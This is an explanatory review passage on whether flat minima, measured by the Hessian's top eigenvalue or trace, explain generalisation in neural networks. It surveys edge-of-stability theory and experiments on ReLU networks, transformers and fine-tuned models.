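Keskar and colleagues found that large batches gave lower test accuracy and higher sharpness, but their box measure of sharpness may rank minima differently from the top eigenvalue. They also varied sharpness only by changing the batch size, which could affect test accuracy in other ways.

In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained a large set of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, using a wide range of settings, and compared how well many proposed measures predicted generalisation. According to *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026), measures based on sharpness had the strongest correlation with generalisation, although this does not show that flatness causes better generalisation. The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test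 error minus the share in which it does not. A τ of 0.5 means that the sharper model has the higher test error in 75% of pairs.

The result does not apply to every definition of sharpness. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, cite the same study as evidence that the standard definitions, which do not adjust for the scale of the weights, correlate poorly with generalisation. They also report an argument by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues that the study's protocol can hide cases in which a measure fails. Batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay all change the amount of noise in SGD, so a study that varies all of them may be measuring a single trend several times.

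### Lowering the top eigenvalue on purpose

Kaur and colleagues tested the top eigenvalue itself. They trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation until it classified 99% of the training images correctly. With batches of 100 images, larger learning rates led to lower sharpness and higher test accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. With batches of 5,000, the sharpness fell in line with 2/η, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain learning rate. The benefit of larger learning rates shrank as the batch size grew, and at some large batch sizes they reduced test accuracy.

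The small-batch runs were flatter overall, so Kaur and colleagues checked whether flatness might still help once the sharpness is low enough. They compared small-batch and large-batch runs that had reached similar sharpness, and the small-batch runs were still much more accurate on test images.

Their next test relied on the linear scaling rule, under which test accuracy in small-batch training depends mainly on the ratio of batch size to learning rate. They kept this ratio at 20,000 while raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.025 and the batch size from 100 to 500. The sharpness fell and the accuracy hardly changed. A 32-layer residual network without batch normalisation behaved the same way.

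They also varied SAM, dropout and batch normalisation. They tested dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, on a small fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the other two on VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Change in training | Top eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch size 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batch size 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
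| Higher learning rate and batch size, same ratio | Falls | About the same |
| Larger SAM radius ρ, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Larger SAM radius ρ, large batches | Falls | Flat or slightly lower |
| The same, with batch normalisation | Falls | Rises |
| Dropout up to a probability of 0.2 | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Dropout at much higher probabilities | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalisation, low learning rate | Similar or lower | Falls |
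| Adding batch normalisation, high learning rate | Similar | Rises |

The dropout result is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because switching off 70% of the units can hurt a network for reasons unrelated to curvature. The batch-normalisation result is stronger evidence, because networks with and without normalisation, trained at the same learning rate, ended with similar sharpness but different test accuracy. For normalised networks, Kaur and colleagues measured sharpness at eight points between two successive iterates and took the largest value, since the sharpness at the iterates themselves can be misleading.

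SAM with batch normalisation supports the hypothesis, since it improved accuracy even with large batches, but this comparison used only one random seed. Kaur and colleagues limit their conclusion to the top eigenvalue and note that the Hessian trace may behave differently.

All of these solutions came from ordinary training, unlike the rescaled networks of Dinh and colleagues. Earlier work had also found such exceptions. Diego Granziol reported in 2020 that a penalty on the squared weights can lead to sharper minima that generalise well, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* reported that the correlation breaks down when Adam replaces SGD.

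### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues moved the comparison to larger and newer models. They mainly used adaptive sharpness, the rescaling-invariant measure on which ASAM is based. For each group of 256 training examples, they searched for the weight shift that increased the loss most, then averaged these increases over the groups. They computed sharpness both with and without normalising the network's outputs, because scaling up the outputs lowers sharpness under cross-entropy.

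They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well but some sharp models may too.

| Models | Number | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Weak on ImageNet, negative on altered versions of it |
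| BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 50 | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on normalisation |
| Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | −0.68 without normalisation |

A value of −0.68 means the sharper model had the lower test error in 84% of pairs. Neither hypothesis held in any of these settings.

The ImageNet models had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were large differences to predict. With normalised outputs, the measure separated models trained with dropout or stochastic depth (which randomly skips layers) from those trained without, but this grouping did not match the differences in test error. Models pretrained on a larger image collection generalised much better, though their sharpness was similar or higher.

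The BERT language models differed only in their random seed. They performed almost equally on ordinary test sentences, but on one part of a test set designed to catch shortcuts, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not predict which models would fail.

The CIFAR-10 experiments test possible explanations for these failures. The ImageNet models had not reached zero training error, so their gradients could have dominated the worst-case measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore kept only CIFAR-10 models with at most 1% training error and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. For ResNets, the correlation was strong among models trained with the same data augmentation but disappeared across these groups. Vision Transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and models with the same test error could differ in sharpness by a factor of ten.

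In both kinds of network, sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, especially within each augmentation group. Low sharpness therefore goes with good generalisation only if a high learning rate suits the task. A high learning rate helps when training a ResNet from scratch but hurts when fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images. Large steps destroy features that make CLIP robust to unusual images, so the models fine-tuned with high learning rates did worse on drawings and other altered versions of ImageNet, even though they were flatter.

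This study mostly measured how much the loss increased over a finite distance after rescaling, so it does not directly test the top eigenvalue. But rescaling is the best-known correction for the eigenvalue's dependence on the scale of the weights, and even with it the study found no general link between sharpness and generalisation.

### What the limit guarantees in one dimension

For small networks, the link between sharpness and the learned function can be made exact. Take a network with one input x, one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared loss. Its output is a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. In 2021, Rotem Mulayoff and colleagues proved that at a perfect fit

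1 + 2 Σₖ |cₖ| g(xₖ) ≤ S

where cₖ is the change in slope at the kink xₖ. The weight g(x) is larger when more training inputs lie on both sides of x. To compute it, take the inputs on one side, square their share of the data, and multiply by their average distance from x and by √(1 + m²), where m is their average position. Do the same for the other side and take the smaller result.

The 1 comes from the constant that the network adds to its output. Changing this constant shifts every output by the same amount, which alone contributes a curvature of 1. The sum comes from the hidden units. A unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b changes the slope by ab. The output's sensitivity to a is proportional to b, and its sensitivity to b is proportional to a, so rescaling the weights to reduce one sensitivity increases the other. As in the two-parameter example, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|,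 so a large change in slope forces high curvature.

This partly answers the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues. Rescaling can make a simple function look arbitrarily sharp, but it can't make a function with many strong bends look flat. In this setting, low sharpness therefore implies a simple function, but a function that looks sharp may be simple or complicated.

Combined with the stability limit S ≤ 2/η, the inequality gives

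Σₖ |cₖ| g(xₖ) ≤ 1/η − ½

At η = 0.1 the right-hand side is 9.5. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. A single kink at the centre can change the slope by at most about 68, while one at x = 0.9 can change it by up to about 55,000. The limit is useful where there is plenty of data on both sides, but almost meaningless near the edges.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumption of a perfect fit. For inputs between −R and R, with R at least 1, it adds R√(2L) to the right-hand side of the limit, where L is the training loss. This term bounds the effect of the residual part of the Hessian.

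They then showed that stable minima cannot fit pure noise unless the learning rate is very small. When n inputs are equally spaced between −1 and 1, neighbouring inputs are about 2/n apart. If the true function is zero and each label has an independent random error of typical size σ, a function that fits every label has slopes of order σn. The slope changes by a similar amount at almost every input, so the sizes of these changes add up to order σn². The sharpness must then be at least of this order, so gradient descent can converge to a perfect fit only if η is of order 1/n² or smaller, however many units the network has.

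Qiao and colleagues prove that, at larger learning rates, networks that satisfy the limit have small errors away from the edges of the data. With n training examples, the gap between training and test error is at most of order n^(−2/5), and the mean squared distance from the true function is at most of order n^(−4/5), both up to logarithmic factors. The second rate is close to the best that any method can achieve for functions with limited total bending. Methods that are linear in the labels, including very wide networks that behave like linear models, cannot do better than n^(−2/3).

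These results apply to any solution that meets the limit, but Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds one. The second bound assumes that the network fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. A very large learning rate can make this impossible by permitting only functions that are too smooth to follow the true one. In their experiments, the error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate.

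### Higher dimensions

With several inputs, stability still limits how much a network bends. Nacson, Mulayoff and Ongie (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved this for the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives over all input directions. They also showed that this limit can reduce accuracy. ReLU networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, but stable ones cannot approximate some functions unless the learning rate shrinks to zero. A stable network with two hidden layers can represent one such function exactly.

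The protection against overfitting becomes much weaker as the number of input dimensions d grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for inputs spread evenly over a ball, the gap between training and test error goes to zero as the number of examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 1,400 times as much in 20. For networks that weight decay keeps small, the known bound falls as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data halves it.

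The stability limit is again weakest near the edge of the data. A unit with threshold t switches on only for inputs that lie farther than t from the centre in its direction. For data in a ball of radius 1, the factor that weights a unit in the stability limit falls roughly as (1 − t)^(d+2) near the edge. At t = 0.9 this is 10⁻³ in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. A high-dimensional ball also has exponentially many separate directions, so many units can each respond to a few examples with large weights. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

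One experiment trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in 10 dimensions. At a learning rate of η = 0.9, the sharpness oscillated around the threshold 2/η ≈ 2.2, and each unit responded to at most 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. A run with weight decay and a low learning rate reached an error of 0.055.

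Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so a ball may be a poor model for them. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) replies to the pessimistic result on these grounds. If the inputs lie in a collection of m-dimensional balls inside a much higher-dimensional space, the generalisation gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), which does not depend on the larger dimension. The bound still shrinks slowly, since halving it with m = 2 takes 256 times as much data. The result is therefore better at explaining which kinds of data are favourable than at predicting actual errors.

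When all the inputs lie on a sphere, there is no protection. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues construct networks that fit any labels exactly and still satisfy the stability limit. A short calculation shows how flat such a network can be. Take n different inputs of length 1 and give each its own hidden unit, with a threshold so close to that input that no other training input activates the unit. Let hᵢ be the activation on input i and vᵢ the outgoing weight, with hᵢvᵢ = yᵢ. The gradient of the output on example i has squared length

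1 + hᵢ² + 2vᵢ²

where the 1 comes from the added constant. If we choose hᵢ² = 2vᵢ², this equals 1 + 2√2|yᵢ|. The gradients of different examples overlap only in the added constant, so

S ≤ 1 + (2√2/n) · max |yᵢ|

With 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, the sharpness is at most 1.003, and no exact fit can have a sharpness below 1. This network is almost as flat as an exact fit can be, yet it has memorised its training labels and outputs zero on nearly every new input. Its trace is also low, at most 1 + 2√2 (about 3.8), so a low trace does not prevent memorisation here either.

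Wu and Su prove a positive result for data on a sphere that seems to conflict with this. Their ReLU networks have no thresholds, so every unit responds to half of the sphere and none can respond to only one example. With more than d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, they bound the test error of a stable minimum by order d/(η²n) for gradient descent and 1/(η²n) for SGD with one example per step. The bounds are equal if gradient descent uses a learning rate √d times that of SGD. SGD still generalised better in experiments with this adjustment, which the theory does not explain.

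### When the trace matters and the top eigenvalue does not

Wu and Su found a clearer difference between the two measures in diagonal linear networks. These compute Σⱼ aⱼbⱼxⱼ, which is an ordinary linear model with coefficients βⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, and there are enough examples, then at a perfect fit approximately

S = maxⱼ (aⱼ² + bⱼ²) and tr H = Σⱼ (aⱼ² + bⱼ²)

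Since aⱼ² + bⱼ² is at least 2|βⱼ|, the stability limit for gradient descent implies |βⱼ| ≤ 1/η for each coefficient. SGD with one example per step limits the trace, which implies the stronger bound Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ 1/η. With d = 1,000 inputs and η = 0.1, the absolute values of the coefficients can add up to 10,000 under gradient descent but only 10 under SGD. The limit on the sum is enough to guarantee good generalisation from a number of examples proportional to log d, but the limit on each coefficient is too weak for that.

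In an experiment with 1,000 input variables, 300 examples and a true function that used only three of the variables, the test error of SGD fell sharply as the learning rate rose. The test error of gradient descent and the top eigenvalue hardly changed. This experiment falls outside Wu and Su's proof of the formula for S, which covers only cases with at least about as many examples as input variables.

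Their conclusion also depends on inputs with mean zero. They note that a 2022 paper by Nacson and colleagues gave a guarantee for gradient descent when every input has a non-zero mean μⱼ. To see why the mean matters, average the gradient of the output over the data. Its components are bⱼμⱼ and aⱼμⱼ, and the curvature in the direction of this average gradient is at least its squared length, so

S ≥ Σⱼ μⱼ²(aⱼ² + bⱼ²)

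The top eigenvalue then limits a weighted version of the trace. Shifting the data therefore changes whether the top eigenvalue can control generalisation.

Which measure best predicts generalisation also depends on the function to be learned. For the same kind of network, Andriushchenko and colleagues choose a rescaling under which average-case sharpness equals Σⱼ |βⱼ| and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βⱼ|. Low average-case sharpness favours solutions that use few inputs, while low worst-case sharpness favours solutions that spread the weight evenly. They trained 200 such networks on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The best measure, an adaptive trace, had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss and could move in the opposite direction to the adaptive top eigenvalue.

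### Low norm against low sharpness

A larger learning rate changes more than the sharpness. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compares networks trained by full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights to the same training loss, at many different learning rates. The results change abruptly at a critical learning rate

η_c = 2/s_GF

where s_GF is the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches before it attains that training loss. Below η_c, all runs end with nearly the same sharpness and the same ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. Above it, the final sharpness falls roughly as 2/η while the norm rises roughly in proportion to η. If s_GF is 200, for example, learning rates of 0.002 and 0.008 should lead to similar solutions, and the trade-off begins at 0.01.

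The pattern appeared in fully connected networks, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision Transformer, with both squared loss and cross-entropy. The ℓ₂ norm also rose at learning rates above η_c. A small norm, like low sharpness, is a common explanation for good generalisation, so a higher learning rate improves one supposed advantage and weakens the other.

The lowest test loss always came at a learning rate above η_c. In a network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits with squared loss, test loss fell and then rose as the learning rate increased. The same network on CIFAR-10 showed a weaker version of this pattern with cross-entropy and did not show it with squared loss.

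*Conflicting Biases* illustrates the conflict with a model that computes Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ and trains on a single example. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the target is 2. The model fits the example perfectly when w₁² + 2w₂² = 2. At any such fit, the sharpness is 4(w₁² + 4w₂²) and the size of the coefficients is w₁² + w₂².

| Perfect fit (w₁², w₂²) | Size of coefficients | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 16 |
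| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 12 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 8 |

The solution with the smallest coefficients puts all the weight on the larger input, and the one with the lowest sharpness puts it all on the smaller input. Gradient flow from small, equal weights ends near the first solution. Gradient descent cannot settle there if η is above 0.125, and no perfect fit is stable if η is above 0.25. The paper proves that, for this kind of regression, neither solution minimises the expected test error, though the one with the smallest coefficients does better than the one with the lowest sharpness. In a similar classification model, lower sharpness does better. These models are much simpler than a real network, but they show that whether flatter solutions generalise better can depend on the task.

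### Does the instability itself help?

In *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) report the most favourable results for large learning rates without mini-batch noise. They trained hundreds of networks by full-batch gradient descent until each network fitted more than 99.99% of its training examples. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and on Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy barely changed with the learning rate below the stability threshold, rose sharply above it, and fell again when the learning rate became extreme.

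They then trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and on a version ten times as large that includes fixed random crops and mirror images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Training diverged at η = 6.4.

| Network and data | η = 0.1 | η = 0.4 | η = 1.6 | η = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 50,000 images | 67.09 | 70.53 | 72.70 | 73.56 |
| VGG-19, 500,000 images | 78.12 | 81.73 | 84.01 | 84.07 |
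| ResNet-20, 500,000 images | 83.66 | 86.06 | 86.95 | 87.32 |

This seems to contradict Kaur and colleagues, whose large-batch runs stopped improving as the learning rate rose. Normalisation may explain the difference. Wang and Roberts used a version of batch normalisation with fixed groups of 1,024 images, and Kaur and colleagues also found that large learning rates helped large-batch training when the network had batch normalisation. In both studies, the learning rate affected test accuracy, but neither study shows that it did so through the top eigenvalue.

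Wang and Roberts propose that the instability matters because it rotates the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. They prove that this rotation occurs in a two-parameter product model and measure it in a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. They conjecture that, over repeated instabilities, the run moves into regions where the loss curves less. To test this, they train at a high learning rate and then switch to a low one, which lets the sharpness rise again. Runs that spent longer at the high rate ended with lower sharpness, and most of the flatter networks also generalised better.

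However, that experiment changes the sharpness and the training history together. When Wang and Roberts fixed the learning rate and varied only the initial weights, sharpness could fail to distinguish better models from worse ones. They describe this evidence as preliminary and conclude that sharpness may not cause good generalisation. In some cases, the amount of eigenvector rotation predicted generalisation better.

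The hypothesis still has supporters. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes the top eigenvalue as more important for generalisation than the trace, but this is a remark about earlier research, and the paper's own contribution is a formula that bounds the eigenvalue. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that sharpness criteria, including the trace, are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. It also suggests that measuring any single solution may be the wrong approach at the edge of stability, where the parameters keep oscillating and there may be no single point that represents the run.
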